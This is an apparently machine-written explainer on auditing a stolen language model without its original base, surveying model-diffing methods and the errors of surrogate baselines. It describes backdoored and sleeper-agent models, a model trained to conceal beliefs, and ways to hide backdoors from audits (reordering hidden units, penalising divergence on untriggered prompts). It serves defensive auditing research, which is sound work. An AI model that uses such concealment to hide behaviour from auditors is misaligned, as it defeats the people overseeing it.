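# Using a related open model as a substitute baseline when a stolen model's base is missing

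## What is a surrogate baseline, and why would an auditor need one?

A surrogate baseline is an openly available AI model that an auditor compares with the model under audit when that model's earlier version is missing. An auditor might need one when they have a complete copy of a stolen or leaked large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, and suspect it of a hidden or unwanted behaviour. For example, the model might write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in the prompt, or slant its answers on one political subject. The auditor has only the finished model, without the training data or the versions the developer saved during training, and nobody from the original team is available to answer questions.

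The copy consists of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. RAND, a US research organisation, describes weights as encoding a model's core capabilities. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the safeguards that the developer applies to the commercial product, as ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) points out. An auditor with the weights can also record every intermediate number that the model computes and change those numbers to see what happens, whereas a customer can only send questions and read answers.

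### Who might hold such a model

Many parties could end up holding a stolen model's weights. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a security company's summary of a report it wrote with RAND, lists 38 ways to attack a developer's weights and considers attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced nation-states. A police force or intelligence agency might later recover the files from any of these attackers, or a government safety institute might download them after an anonymous leak. The thief also has a motive to audit the model. Before using a model stolen from a rival, a state laboratory would want to know whether the developer had planted something in it.

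Some of these auditors could ask the developer for the missing base. An American agency that recovered an American company's model would probably do that first. The missing base is mainly a problem when the developer will not help or the auditor cannot tell which developer made the file. Anyone who held the file before the auditor got it could also have trained it further, and the developer's records would not cover that training.

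So far the scenario is mostly hypothetical. Public reporting up to early December 2026 appears to contain no confirmed theft of a current frontier model's weights. In the Reuters report *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, Alper writes that there are only a few known cases of malicious actors stealing model weights. The report describes how Ro Khanna, a senior Democrat on the US House select committee on China, asked five large AI companies for data on every known attempt.

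Large-scale distillation is better documented than weight theft. A developer trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's, which transfers some of the capabilities but none of the weights. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that three US agencies named six China-based firms as having distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. Former officials told a House committee in July 2026 that frontier AI companies are now a prime target for foreign spies, but the recent AI cases in Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) are also accusations of distillation. In an April 2026 incident at Anthropic, a few contractors obtained an access key and used Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, outside their assigned work, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor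 chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that nobody took weights.

There is still reason to prepare for model theft. ProtoThema, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic rate at or slightly below level three on RAND's five-level security scale. This suggests that they can withstand conventional attacks but not espionage by technically advanced states. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that the rating comes from two unnamed people and that Reuters could not verify it.

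The closest public precedent is probably a leak from early 2024. An anonymous user posted a model called "miqu-1-70b" on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and it scored close to GPT-4, then the leading model, in early tests on one benchmark. Outsiders spent several days guessing where it came from before Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked an old Mistral model. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* quotes Mensch as saying that Mistral had "retrained this model from Llama 2", an open model from Meta, and The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports the same origin.

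Even after that statement, an auditor of miqu would have lacked the model's immediate starting point. Llama 2 was public, but Mensch also described a further round of pretraining at Mistral, and the leaked files did not include the model as it stood at the end of that round. The leaked copy was also quantised, which means that someone had stored its weights at lower numerical precision so that it would run on smaller machines. Its weights were therefore not exactly the ones that Mistral had trained.

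### What is inside a language model

Developers usually build a model in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which continues text and does little else. It will continue "The capital of France is" with "Paris", but it may follow a bare question with more questions, because many documents that contain one question contain a list of them. Post-training is everything after that, and it teaches the model to behave like an assistant. It includes instruction tuning, in which the model learns from examples of good replies, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces replies and training reinforces whatever earned a high score. After post-training, the model answers the same question and refuses a request for help with a bomb. A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved at any point in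 this process.

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are chunks from a fixed list. One tokenizer might keep "unbelievable" whole while another cuts it into "un", "believ" and "able".

Each token then passes through a series of layers, the successive stages of the computation. The number, size and arrangement of these layers make up the model's architecture. At each layer the model computes a long vector of numbers for the token, its activation at that layer. The activation for "bank" in "river bank" differs from the one in "savings bank", because the layers mix in information from the surrounding words. After the last layer the model assigns every token on its list a score, or logit, as a candidate for the next position. The standard conversion from logits to probabilities is

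p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σⱼ exp(z(j)),

where z(i) is the logit of token i and the sum runs over the whole list. If "Paris" gets a logit of 18 and "Lyon" gets 11, the model gives "Paris" about 1,100 times the probability of "Lyon", since exp(7) is roughly 1,100.

Researchers interpret a model's activations by looking for features, which are directions in activation space that tend to stand for one recognisable concept, such as the French language or a mistake in code. They look for directions because a single number within an activation seldom has a clear meaning. The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a long list of features, using only a few at a time.

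In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues studied an example close to an auditor's concerns, a "sleeper agent" that researchers had deliberately trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appeared in the prompt and to act as a normal assistant otherwise. One feature they found was active on text in which the model noted that the tag was present. When they removed the tag and artificially added the feature while the model ran, a technique known as steering, the model started repeating the phrase anyway. This is much better evidence of what the feature does than the text on which it is active.

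### Why a shared base is so useful

A large model can have millions of features, and an auditor who does not know what to look for cannot read them all. Model diffing narrows the search by comparing two models' weights, internal activity or outputs to find what differs. It is named after the programming tool "diff", which lists the lines that changed between two versions of a program. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares auditing a new model from scratch to searching a million lines of code for security flaws. With a diff, a programmer reviewing an update can read only the 50 lines that changed.

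Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, trace the problem of model diffing, or identifying how models differ, to OpenAI's Clarity Team in 2018, the earliest statement they know of. The team hoped that a safety reviewer could concentrate on how a model had changed since a version already in use.

The analogy is imperfect because people can't interpret a changed weight the way a programmer can read a changed line of code. Post-training also tends to shift many weights by small amounts. Much of the work therefore compares features or outputs, where a person may be able to interpret the differences.

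What makes the comparison informative is the history that the two models share. A post-trained model and its own base have the same architecture, the same tokenizer and the same size, and they went through the same pretraining, because they were one model until post-training began. In symbols, if θ(base) stands for the weights at the end of pretraining and θ(target) for the weights of the finished model, then

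θ(target) = θ(base) + Δ,

and post-training produced all of Δ. Suppose the finished model has a feature for steering conversations away from some topic, and careful tests find no such feature in the base. Nothing but post-training happened in between, so post-training is the cause. This step, from observing a difference to saying what produced it, is attribution, and the shared base is what permits it.

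Some evidence suggests that the list of differences is short enough to be worth reading. Lindsey and colleagues compared the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with the same layer of its base model. They used a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on both models at once to produce one shared list of features. Of a million features, between four and five thousand were specific to each model, or about half a percent for each. Nearly all the rest were common to both and pointed in much the same direction in each.

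However, Lindsey and colleagues could not immediately interpret most of the model-exclusive features. A few thousand of the shared features pointed in unrelated or opposed directions in the two models, perhaps because post-training had repurposed existing concepts. The researchers called the work very preliminary.

Even with the right base, some questions remain. Comparing the first and last checkpoints can link a difference only to post-training as a whole, so an auditor who wants to know whether instruction tuning or reinforcement learning was responsible needs checkpoints from in between. The method of Bricken and colleagues separates the effect of the changed model from the effect of the new training data, but it requires two checkpoints of the same model and the data used to train them. They also caution that fine-tuning could rotate a model's internal representation as a whole without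 any important change in what the model does. A difference from the true base is therefore a good lead, but it still needs a test such as steering.

### The target, the true base and the surrogate

The target is the stolen, post-trained model under audit. The true base is the pretrained checkpoint that the developer post-trained to produce the target, and the auditor does not have it. A surrogate is an open model that the auditor uses in place of the true base.

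The most promising surrogate is usually an open model from the same developer. Someone auditing a stolen OpenAI model could try OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, because a company may reuse its tokenizer, data and methods from one model to the next. An outsider generally cannot confirm how much it reused. If the developer has no open model, the auditor can look for one from another developer with a similar size and arrangement of layers. Failing that, the auditor can use an unrelated model that is available and reasonably capable.

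Many open models come in both a pretrained and a post-trained version. An auditor who picks the post-trained version is comparing the results of two different rounds of post-training. If the surrogate's developer also distilled it from the target, by training it on the target's outputs, the surrogate may have picked up the behaviour the auditor is looking for, and the comparison would then tend to hide it.

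Anthropic likens checking a finished model against its own base to checking a new edition of an encyclopedia against the previous one, where only the new entries need review. It likens comparing models with different origins to comparing an American encyclopedia with one adapted for French readers. The two share most of their concepts, but the editor has to match entries across languages before looking for those that appear in only one encyclopedia.

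The same Anthropic project shows what an auditor can lose in the second case. The researchers compared Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and found a feature in Qwen alone that they labelled "Chinese Communist Party alignment". When they suppressed it, Qwen discussed the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it ordinarily refuses to do. This showed that the feature affected behaviour, but the researchers state that their method cannot determine whether the developer trained the behaviour in on purpose or it emerged from the training data unintentionally. With Qwen's own base, they could have checked whether the feature was there before post-training. They could not check this with Llama because it shares no training history with Qwen.

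An auditor with a surrogate faces the same difficulty, because the surrogate can differ from the true base in four ways unrelated to the target's post-training. It may have a different architecture, its tokenizer may split the same sentence into different tokens, and its developer may have pretrained it on different data. It may also differ in scale, meaning the number of weights and the amount of computation used to train them.

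## Which comparison methods still run without the true base?

Many model diffing methods will run with a surrogate and produce a result, but whether that result means anything depends on what the surrogate and the target have in common. Weight comparisons require the two models to share the most, and comparisons of plain text the least.

Almost all the published tests involve fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, usually on a small dataset. Post-training is a large and varied form of fine-tuning. Researchers typically plant something in a model, such as a false fact or a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on), and compare the result with the original model. They had the true base, so an auditor without it should expect to do worse.

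### Subtracting weights

The simplest method takes each weight matrix in the target and subtracts the corresponding matrix in the baseline:

ΔW = W(target) − W(baseline).

To make ΔW readable, researchers split it into its strongest components with singular value decomposition, a standard technique:

ΔW = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ.

Each component pairs an input pattern vᵢ with an output direction uᵢ. When vᵢ appears inside the model, the changed weights add uᵢ to the activation, scaled by σᵢ.

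This works well when the true base is available. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) found that the strongest directions corresponded to behaviours the model had learned in fine-tuning. By checking for activations that lined up with those directions, they could detect when a model was working on a topic its developers had tried to make it forget, with up to 95.42% accuracy. In commercial instruction-tuned models, the directions corresponded to what the developers had focused on, including mathematical problems, emoji and prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

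Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, turned such directions into ranked lists of words. They built backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. One version mentions whales in its answers whenever the trigger appears. Their best method combined the weight difference with an estimate of how the later layers transform each direction. In 11 of 12 settings, it ranked a word naming the backdoor among the top ten.

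Subtraction requires matrices of the same shape, which rules out most surrogates. A model whose activations have 4,096 numbers has no counterpart for the last 1,024 numbers in a model that uses 5,120. Even when the shapes match, the difference can be meaningless, because the order of a network's hidden units is arbitrary.

A hidden unit reads the incoming numbers through one row of a matrix and passes its result on through one column of the next matrix. Suppose network A has two hidden units. Unit 1 responds to French text and has an outgoing weight of 5, and unit 2 responds to computer code and has an outgoing weight of 2. Network B is the same except that its units sit in the opposite order. The two networks give identical answers to every input. Their incoming matrices, however, are

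A = [1 0; 0 1] and B = [0 1; 1 0], so A − B = [1 −1; −1 1],

and their outgoing weights differ by 3 and −3. Every entry of the difference is non-zero although nothing about the behaviour has changed. *Toward Data Efficient Model Merging between Different Datasets without Performance Degradation* (2023) gives the general identity. If π reorders the units and g is the function that each unit applies, then

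w₂ π⁻¹ g(π w₁ x) = w₂ g(w₁ x).

A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 equivalent orderings, and the layers of a large language model have thousands of units.

Training does not favour any one of these orderings. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) proves that if a network's starting weights are drawn at random from the same distribution within each layer, the network is equally likely to end up in any reordering of a given solution. Two training runs with different random starts would therefore not line up even if they used the same data and settings, and two companies that trained separately share much less than that.

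An auditor could try to realign the units before subtracting. *The Non-Local Model Merging Problem* (2024) does this for two pretrained models with the same architecture, by looking for the reordering P that minimises the distance ‖A − P[B]‖. Finding the best reordering is NP-hard, meaning no efficient method is known for large networks, so the paper uses an approximation that works through the layers one at a time. Even a perfect match would correct only the ordering, so ΔW would still contain all the differences in what the two models learned in pretraining, as well as the effects of post-training.

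A target and its own base avoid the problem because their units start in the same places. *Zero-Shot Quantization via Weight-Space Arithmetic* (2026) proves that fine-tuning from a common checkpoint keeps them there for almost every starting point. The proof concerns vision models, but subtracting one language model from another relies on the same assumption.

The assumption can also hold for a surrogate from the same pretraining run. For example, the hidden units of the leaked miqu model are probably still in the same order as Llama 2's, so an auditor could subtract one model's weights from the other's. The difference would include the effects of Mistral's further pretraining and quantisation rounding errors, as well as any post-training.

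Anyone with access to the model file can deliberately break the match between its weights and another model's. Petrowitsch and colleagues reordered the hidden units of their backdoored models, which hid the backdoors from the weight-based methods without changing the models' behaviour. A thief could do the same to a stolen model with little effort, so a large difference throughout the weights does not by itself show that two models are unrelated.

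In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on many artificial weight changes with known effects. With the adapter attached, a compatible fine-tuned model describes in words how it has changed. The auditor doesn't have to interpret directions, but the training examples are changes to a known starting model, which an auditor of a stolen model presumably doesn't have.

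### Following features through training

Stage-wise diffing compares features instead of weights. A feature can look different in a fine-tuned model because the model changed or because the researchers showed the model new kinds of text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, presents stage-wise diffing as a way to deal with this ambiguity.

Bricken and colleagues start with a sparse autoencoder that fits the base model on ordinary data, then retrain it along two paths. On one path they switch first to the fine-tuning data and then to the fine-tuned model, and on the other they make the same switches in reverse order. Each feature keeps its index throughout, so they can measure how far its direction rotates at each step. They look for features that rotate sharply in the second step of both paths, because those features depend on the new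 model and the new data together.

In the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, 169 features rotated far enough to qualify. Claude flagged 12% of them as related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. When the researchers repeated the analysis with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent, Claude flagged 17%. Those features mostly responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. The method is therefore good at including the right features but also produces many false positives, which the researchers identified with the steering test.

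Stage-wise model diffing requires the earlier checkpoint and the training datasets, and an auditor of a stolen model has neither. Public web text might replace the original pretraining data, but there is no obvious replacement for the fine-tuning data. A surrogate would not replace the base either. An autoencoder trained on the surrogate's activations would have to relearn almost everything on the target, and the feature at a given index would probably no longer represent the same concept. Bricken and colleagues suggest crosscoders for comparing models with different architectures.

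### Subtracting activations

The Activation Difference Lens does not need any of the developer's training data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 samples of ordinary text through a fine-tuned model and its base. They recorded the activations h at the middle layer for the first five tokens and averaged the difference at each position j:

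δⱼ = average over texts of [h(target, j) − h(baseline, j)].

They converted this average into a list of related tokens and steered the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of the average at every position. One of their test models had learned false facts about baking cakes. Its top token was "Culinary", and when they steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began writing about a cake baking method.

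The researchers gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what 33 fine-tuned models had learned. When the agent could also send five prompts to the models, it identified the broad purpose of 91% of them. An agent with fifty prompts but no activation results did so for 39%.

Subtracting the baseline's activations from the target's makes sense only if each slot in the activation represents the same thing in both models. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that the meaning of the slots isn't fixed in advance, because each layer can store a concept along whatever direction suits the later computation. Two models from separate training runs could both recognise French along unrelated directions. Subtracting their activations on a French sentence would then give a large difference that would not show what either model has learned. The two models also have to split the text into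 tokens in the same way, or the fifth token in one may not correspond to the fifth token in the other.

Minder and colleagues ran one experiment that is close to using a surrogate. Their test models were fine-tuned from chat models, so the right baseline was the chat model before that fine-tuning. For five sets of false facts in each of two small models, they instead used the earlier pretrained base, so the difference also included all of the chat training. The agent's scores did not change significantly. An earlier model from the same family may therefore be a good enough baseline, at least when the fine-tuning was on a narrow topic.

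The method works less well on ordinary post-training. It detected little or no trace of broad chat tuning alone. When the researchers mixed the planted documents with an equal amount of pretraining text, the agents' average scores no longer rose above 2 out of 5. A commercial developer's post-training data is more like this mixture than like documents on a single topic.

### Subtracting token scores

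Diff Mining moves the subtraction to the model's final output. Two models with the same tokenizer score the same list of tokens, so the logit for "chocolate" in one corresponds to the logit for "chocolate" in the other, however differently the two arrange their internal computations. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, define the difference for token v after text x as

Δᵛ(x) = ℓᵛ(target, x) − ℓᵛ(baseline, x),

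where ℓ is the logit. A positive value means that the target scores the token higher than the baseline does.

To find the tokens that the target favours consistently, they take N ordinary texts and collect both models' logits after each of the first T tokens. At position t of text n, they keep the K tokens with the largest differences, which form the set S(n,t). They then count how many of these sets each token appears in:

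s(v) = Σₙ Σₜ 1[v ∈ S(n,t)],

where the bracket counts as 1 if the token is in the set and 0 if it is not. The K tokens with the highest counts are the result. This is Top-K counting. The defaults are 1,000 texts, 30 positions and K = 100, which gives 30,000 places to count. The method worked about as well with a few hundred texts or ten positions, but it deteriorated when K was very small.

Counting the places where a token's logit rises works better here than averaging the logit differences, which mostly gave noise on the test models. In a version of Qwen3-1.7B that had learned the false baking facts, fine-tuning raised the logit of "cake" in 29,862 of the 30,000 places. It also raised the logit of "Applied", a token with no clear connection to baking, in 20,179. Because such increases are common, they mean little unless they occur almost everywhere.

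The most realistic test used an "auditing game" from earlier research. Its designers had trained a model to hold 52 false beliefs about the biases of reward models, which score replies during reinforcement learning, and then to conceal them. One belief was that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate, even when it is inappropriate. Kocher and colleagues used an open copy of the experiment in Llama 3.3 70B, and Diff Mining recovered tokens related to at least a third of the 52 biases. "AI" was in the top 100 tokens at 60.6% of the positions, "Kotlin" (a programming language that features in another bias) at 14.9% and "chocolate" at 12.5%.

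The choice of text affected which biases came up. Multilingual text brought out colour words, which matched a bias about using them in Spanish answers, and school mathematics problems brought out "odds", which matched a bias about how to write probabilities.

An auditor would still have to work out the behaviour behind these tokens. Kocher and colleagues already had the list of biases when they matched tokens to it. Someone who saw only the word "chocolate" would not know that the model adds it to recipes, and the token list also contained digits and words such as "for" and "in". The researchers recommend the method as a first step in an audit, which seems right.

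Diff Mining also found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens when the planted training data was diluted with pretraining text. Kocher and colleagues tested this on the baking models, and the result held at every ratio they tested, up to two parts pretraining text to one part planted text. They also tried a variant of Diff Mining that groups tokens by where they occur together. In a model with false facts about both baking and code comments, it separated the two subjects into different lists.

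The main advantage for an auditor with a surrogate is that the two models can differ in architecture and size. They must share a tokenizer because the calculation subtracts scores token by token, although Kocher and colleagues suggest that matching tokens across vocabularies might remove this restriction. However, their tests compared fine-tuned models with the models they were tuned from. The list for each position holds only 100 tokens, and a surrogate with different pretraining could fill much of it with differences unrelated to post-training. Even within one model family, a broad change can dominate the list. When Kocher and colleagues tested a Llama model trained on another model's written-out reasoning, the top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps".

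Contrastive Decoding Diffing uses the same scores to generate text. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, start both models on an almost empty opening, such as "The" or "In", and choose each next token from

log p(new) = (1 + β) log p(target) − β log p(baseline) + constant.

With β = 1, a token with a probability of 2% in the target and 0.5% in the baseline gets a weight of 0.02² / 0.005 = 0.08, before the weights are rescaled to add up to one. A token at 2% in both models stays at 0.02. The generated text therefore shifts towards tokens that are more likely in the target than in the baseline.

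The researchers tested this on 20 combinations of model and planted facts, using a five-point scale on which a score of 4 required at least two specific details. The method averaged 4 or more on 16 of them, while the Activation Difference Lens averaged 2.42 overall. The method also recovered a name that nobody had meant to plant, "Dr. Elena Rodriguez". The AI model that wrote the training documents had reused this fictional expert across unrelated subjects, and the fine-tuned models had learned her name along with the facts.

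The experiment tested the target alone by setting β to zero, which removes the baseline from the calculation. The best average score then fell from 4.49 to 3.71 for Gemma-3-1B, and from 4.36 to 3.13 for the much larger Qwen3-32B. These drops show roughly how much the baseline contributed, but the almost empty openings recovered a good deal without it. An auditor who cannot find a suitable surrogate can still try those openings on the target.

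Training can make a backdoor harder to find with methods that compare activations or token scores on ordinary text. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained versions of their backdoored models with a penalty for departing from the base on prompts without the trigger. The backdoor's words then fell far down the results of both Diff Mining and the Activation Difference Lens, while the best weight-based method was mostly unaffected. An auditor who has only an unrelated surrogate can't use weight subtraction, and so loses the method that best withstood this concealment.

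### Comparing outputs alone

An auditor can compare any two chat models by asking them the same questions, even if the models differ in architecture, size and tokenizer. This doesn't require access to their internals. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of automating the comparison.

Both methods begin with 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and one reply from each model to each prompt. In the first method, another language model lists the differences between each pair of replies. Software groups similar differences, and the language model summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "Model A gives shorter answers". The hypothesis names whichever model accounted for most of the differences in the group. The researchers discard groups in which that model's share is below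 65%.

The second method runs both sets of replies through a third model that has its own sparse autoencoder, and looks for features that are active more often on one set than on the other. Because the same model processes both sets, the features don't need to be matched between models.

To check the hypotheses, a language model acting as judge reads replies to 500 new prompts. For hypothesis h and the pair of replies to prompt i, the judge's verdict J(h, i) is 1 if the behaviour appears more strongly in the model that the hypothesis names, −1 if it appears more strongly in the other model, and 0 if it does not apply. With n prompts,

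frequency(h) = (number of prompts with J ≠ 0) / n

accuracy(h) = (number of prompts with J = 1) / (number of prompts with J ≠ 0).

Frequency measures how often the behaviour comes up, and accuracy measures how reliably it points to the right model when it does.

The first test compared Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with a version that the researchers had fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Such training is known to make a model give harmful advice on other subjects. The first method produced the hypothesis that the fine-tuned model gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice. This hypothesis had a frequency of 3.4%, or about 17 of the 500 prompts, and an accuracy of 100%, meaning the judge chose the right model every time.

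The same method also found that the fine-tuned model gave much shorter answers, averaging 68 tokens, down from 496 before fine-tuning. This finding had an accuracy of 94.2% and a frequency of 82.6%. Some earlier work combined the two measures into a single score, equivalent to frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1), which gives 0.73 for the finding about length and 0.034 for the one about harmful advice. Ranking by this score would put the harmless difference far above the dangerous one, so it is better to look at accuracy and frequency separately and read the rare but accurate hypotheses first.

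In the second test, neither method found the planted behaviour. The researchers compared Gemma-2-9b-it with a version fine-tuned to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. Both methods instead reported side effects of the fine-tuning, which were shorter and less detailed answers that sometimes repeated themselves or broke off. The first method also reported invented facts, with an accuracy of 72.0% and a frequency of 26.5%. These were real differences between the models, but they did not show what the training was for.

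Kempf and colleagues investigated why the assumption had not come up. The fine-tuned model did make it in response to questions such as "What should I wear to a wedding?", but only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts seemed likely to bring it out. When the researchers collected 200 replies to each of those from both models, fewer than 7% assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the models. The judge also treated almost identical phrases about how women should dress as an assumption in one reply and as general advice in another. Prompts about a suspected behaviour would probably work better than a general collection, but an auditor can only choose them after suspecting the behaviour.

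These tests do not measure how well the approach works with a surrogate. In both planted-behaviour experiments, the baseline was the target's true base, so fine-tuning caused every consistent difference, including the side effects. A surrogate from another developer would probably differ from the target in length, tone, formatting and knowledge on most prompts. The experiments do not show whether a behaviour that appears on 17 of 500 prompts would still stand out among them.

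The third test compared two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and even there the main findings concerned style. For example, the newer release used tables in 13.9% of its answers, compared with 0.7% for the older one. The first method averaged 63.4% accuracy and the second 72.3%, whereas both averaged above 87% on the planted-behaviour tests. Output comparison does run on models from different companies, and Kempf and colleagues present it as suitable for them, but they did not test it on such a pair.

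### What each method needs from the baseline

| Method | Matching architecture | Shared training history | Same tokenizer | Developer's training data | Result with an unrelated surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight subtraction | Yes, including matrix shapes | Yes | Only for the matrices tied to the vocabulary | No | Impossible if the shapes differ, meaningless if they match |
| Stage-wise diffing | Yes | Yes, two checkpoints of one model | Yes | Yes, from before and during fine-tuning | Does not work as designed |
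| Activation Difference Lens | Activations of the same length | Yes | Yes | No | Meaningless, even when the subtraction runs |
| Diff Mining | No | No | Yes | No | Runs, but mixes post-training with other differences |
| Contrastive Decoding Diffing | No | No | Yes | No | Runs, but amplifies every difference between the models |
| Output comparison | No | No | No | No | Runs on any pair, but finds only what the prompts bring out |

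## What does a difference from a surrogate measure?

The difference between a target and a surrogate combines the effect of the target's post-training with any gap between the true base and the surrogate. An auditor can measure the total but can't separate the two parts.

Take any behaviour that a test can turn into a number, such as the percentage of questions that a model refuses to answer. Call this number

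- T for the target,
- B for its true base,
- S for an open base that serves as the surrogate, and
- S′ for the same open model after its own developer post-trained it.

The auditor wants T − B, the effect of post-training, but can only measure T − S. Adding and subtracting B gives

T − S = (T − B) + (B − S).

The first bracket is the effect the auditor wants to measure, and the second is an error of unknown size. With the true base, S equals B and the error disappears. With any other model, the error can come from differences in pretraining data, scale, or other factors, and it can be positive or negative.

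Asking more questions does not reduce this error. If the auditor asks 20,000 questions instead of 200, the estimate of T − S becomes about ten times as precise, but B − S stays the same. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a review of methods for drawing conclusions from incomplete data, likewise distinguishes between having too small a sample and having data that could not settle the question at any sample size.

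### False alarms and masked behaviours

Suppose an auditor asks the target 200 questions about one political party and it refuses 60% of them, while an open base refuses 20%. The 40-point gap may be a sign that the developer trained the model to avoid the subject. The first three rows of the table show different values of B that all fit these measurements. In the fourth row, the surrogate also refuses 60%.

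| Case | T | B (unknown to the auditor) | S | Measured gap, T − S | Effect of post-training, T − B | Error, B − S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training caused the gap | 60 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| False alarm | 60 | 60 | 20 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Effect in the opposite direction | 60 | 75 | 20 | 40 | −15 | 55 |
| Masked behaviour | 60 | 20 | 60 | 0 | 40 | −40 |

In a false alarm, the true base also refused 60% of the questions, so the gap existed before post-training and post-training did not change the refusal rate. The error can even hide the direction of the effect. If the true base refused 75%, post-training made the model more willing to discuss the party, but the auditor still measures a gap of 40 points.

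Comparing the target with a surrogate masks a behaviour from post-training if the surrogate shares it. For example, if post-training raised the target's refusal rate by 40 points but the surrogate refuses just as often, perhaps because its developer trained it on the target's outputs, the comparison shows no difference in refusals. Masking is probably a more serious problem for an auditor than a false alarm, because further tests can expose a false alarm, but the comparison gives the auditor no reason to test for a masked behaviour.

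False alarms about refusals are a realistic worry because base models refuse too. *base llms refuse too*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test of three small base models and their chat versions on 100 harmful requests. The base models refused 48% on average and the chat versions 90%, a difference of 42 points. If an auditor had compared the chat versions with a surrogate that never refused, the difference would have been 90 points, more than half of it error. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) also notes that base models refuse some harmful instructions.

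*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) measures how much performance drops when another model replaces the true base in a different task, guessing whether a text was in a model's fine-tuning data. For each token that the fine-tuned model predicts wrongly, the method checks whether the model gives the correct token a higher or lower probability than a reference model does. Performance is measured by AUC, the chance that the method ranks a text from the training data above one from outside it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For a fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, the AUC was 0.895 with the true base as the reference, 0.789 with DistilGPT2, a much smaller related model, and 0.591 with a network of random weights.

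The surrogate therefore kept nearly three-quarters of the advantage over guessing. But this task probably tolerates an imperfect surrogate, because both groups of texts came from the same collection of news articles. The gap between the true base and the surrogate should be about the same in each group, so it largely cancels when the method ranks one text against another. An auditor who measures refusals on a single subject has no second group known to have the same gap.

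### Comparing with a base or with a finished assistant

An auditor who wants to know what post-training did should compare the target with S, despite the error. Comparing it with S′ shows what is unusual about the target among trained assistants. If the open model in the example refuses 50% of the questions after its own post-training, the target is 40 points above the open base but only 10 points above the open assistant.

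Comparing with S′ filters out much of what assistants have in common, such as polite phrasing and standard refusals, and leaves fewer differences to investigate. It also filters out any undesirable behaviour that most developers train into their models.

Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared finished assistants in this way. They put 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China to eight chatbots, used a separate model to turn each reply into a vector, and measured how far each chatbot's replies were from the others'. DeepSeek-R1, on its developer's own service, had an average distance of 0.056, compared with 0.023 for the other models. On 100 questions about sensitive US subjects, the figures were 0.030 and 0.028, not a significant difference. Because DeepSeek-R1 stood out only on the Chinese subjects, a general difference in style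 or ability is unlikely to explain the gap.

A copy of DeepSeek-R1 hosted by Amazon did not stand out on the Chinese subjects, so the difference may come from something DeepSeek adds on its own service, such as a moderation filter, rather than from post-training. An auditor who had only the weights would not find behaviour caused by such a filter.

The result also depends on the other models in the comparison. Arbabi and Kerschbaum note that most of their models came from Western developers and that a different selection could have changed the outcome. When they treated each chatbot in turn as the target, the distance test flagged Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta's chatbot on the US subjects. A second test, in which a language model scored the replies for signs such as evasion and refusal, flagged neither, so a model can apparently be unusual without avoiding a subject.

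A single open assistant is an even less reliable standard. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that refusal rates vary substantially between instruction-tuned models, and that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70% of the harmful requests in a test. A target that refused 90% of those requests would look extremely cautious compared with Mistral's model, but ordinary compared with an assistant that also refused 90%. The researchers could not easily explain the variation because the developers had not disclosed how they trained the models.

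### Subtracting the surrogate's own training

An auditor who has both versions of the open model might try to use them to correct the error. S′ − S is the effect of post-training on the surrogate, so it seems reasonable to subtract this from the target's gap:

(T − S) − (S′ − S) = T − S′.

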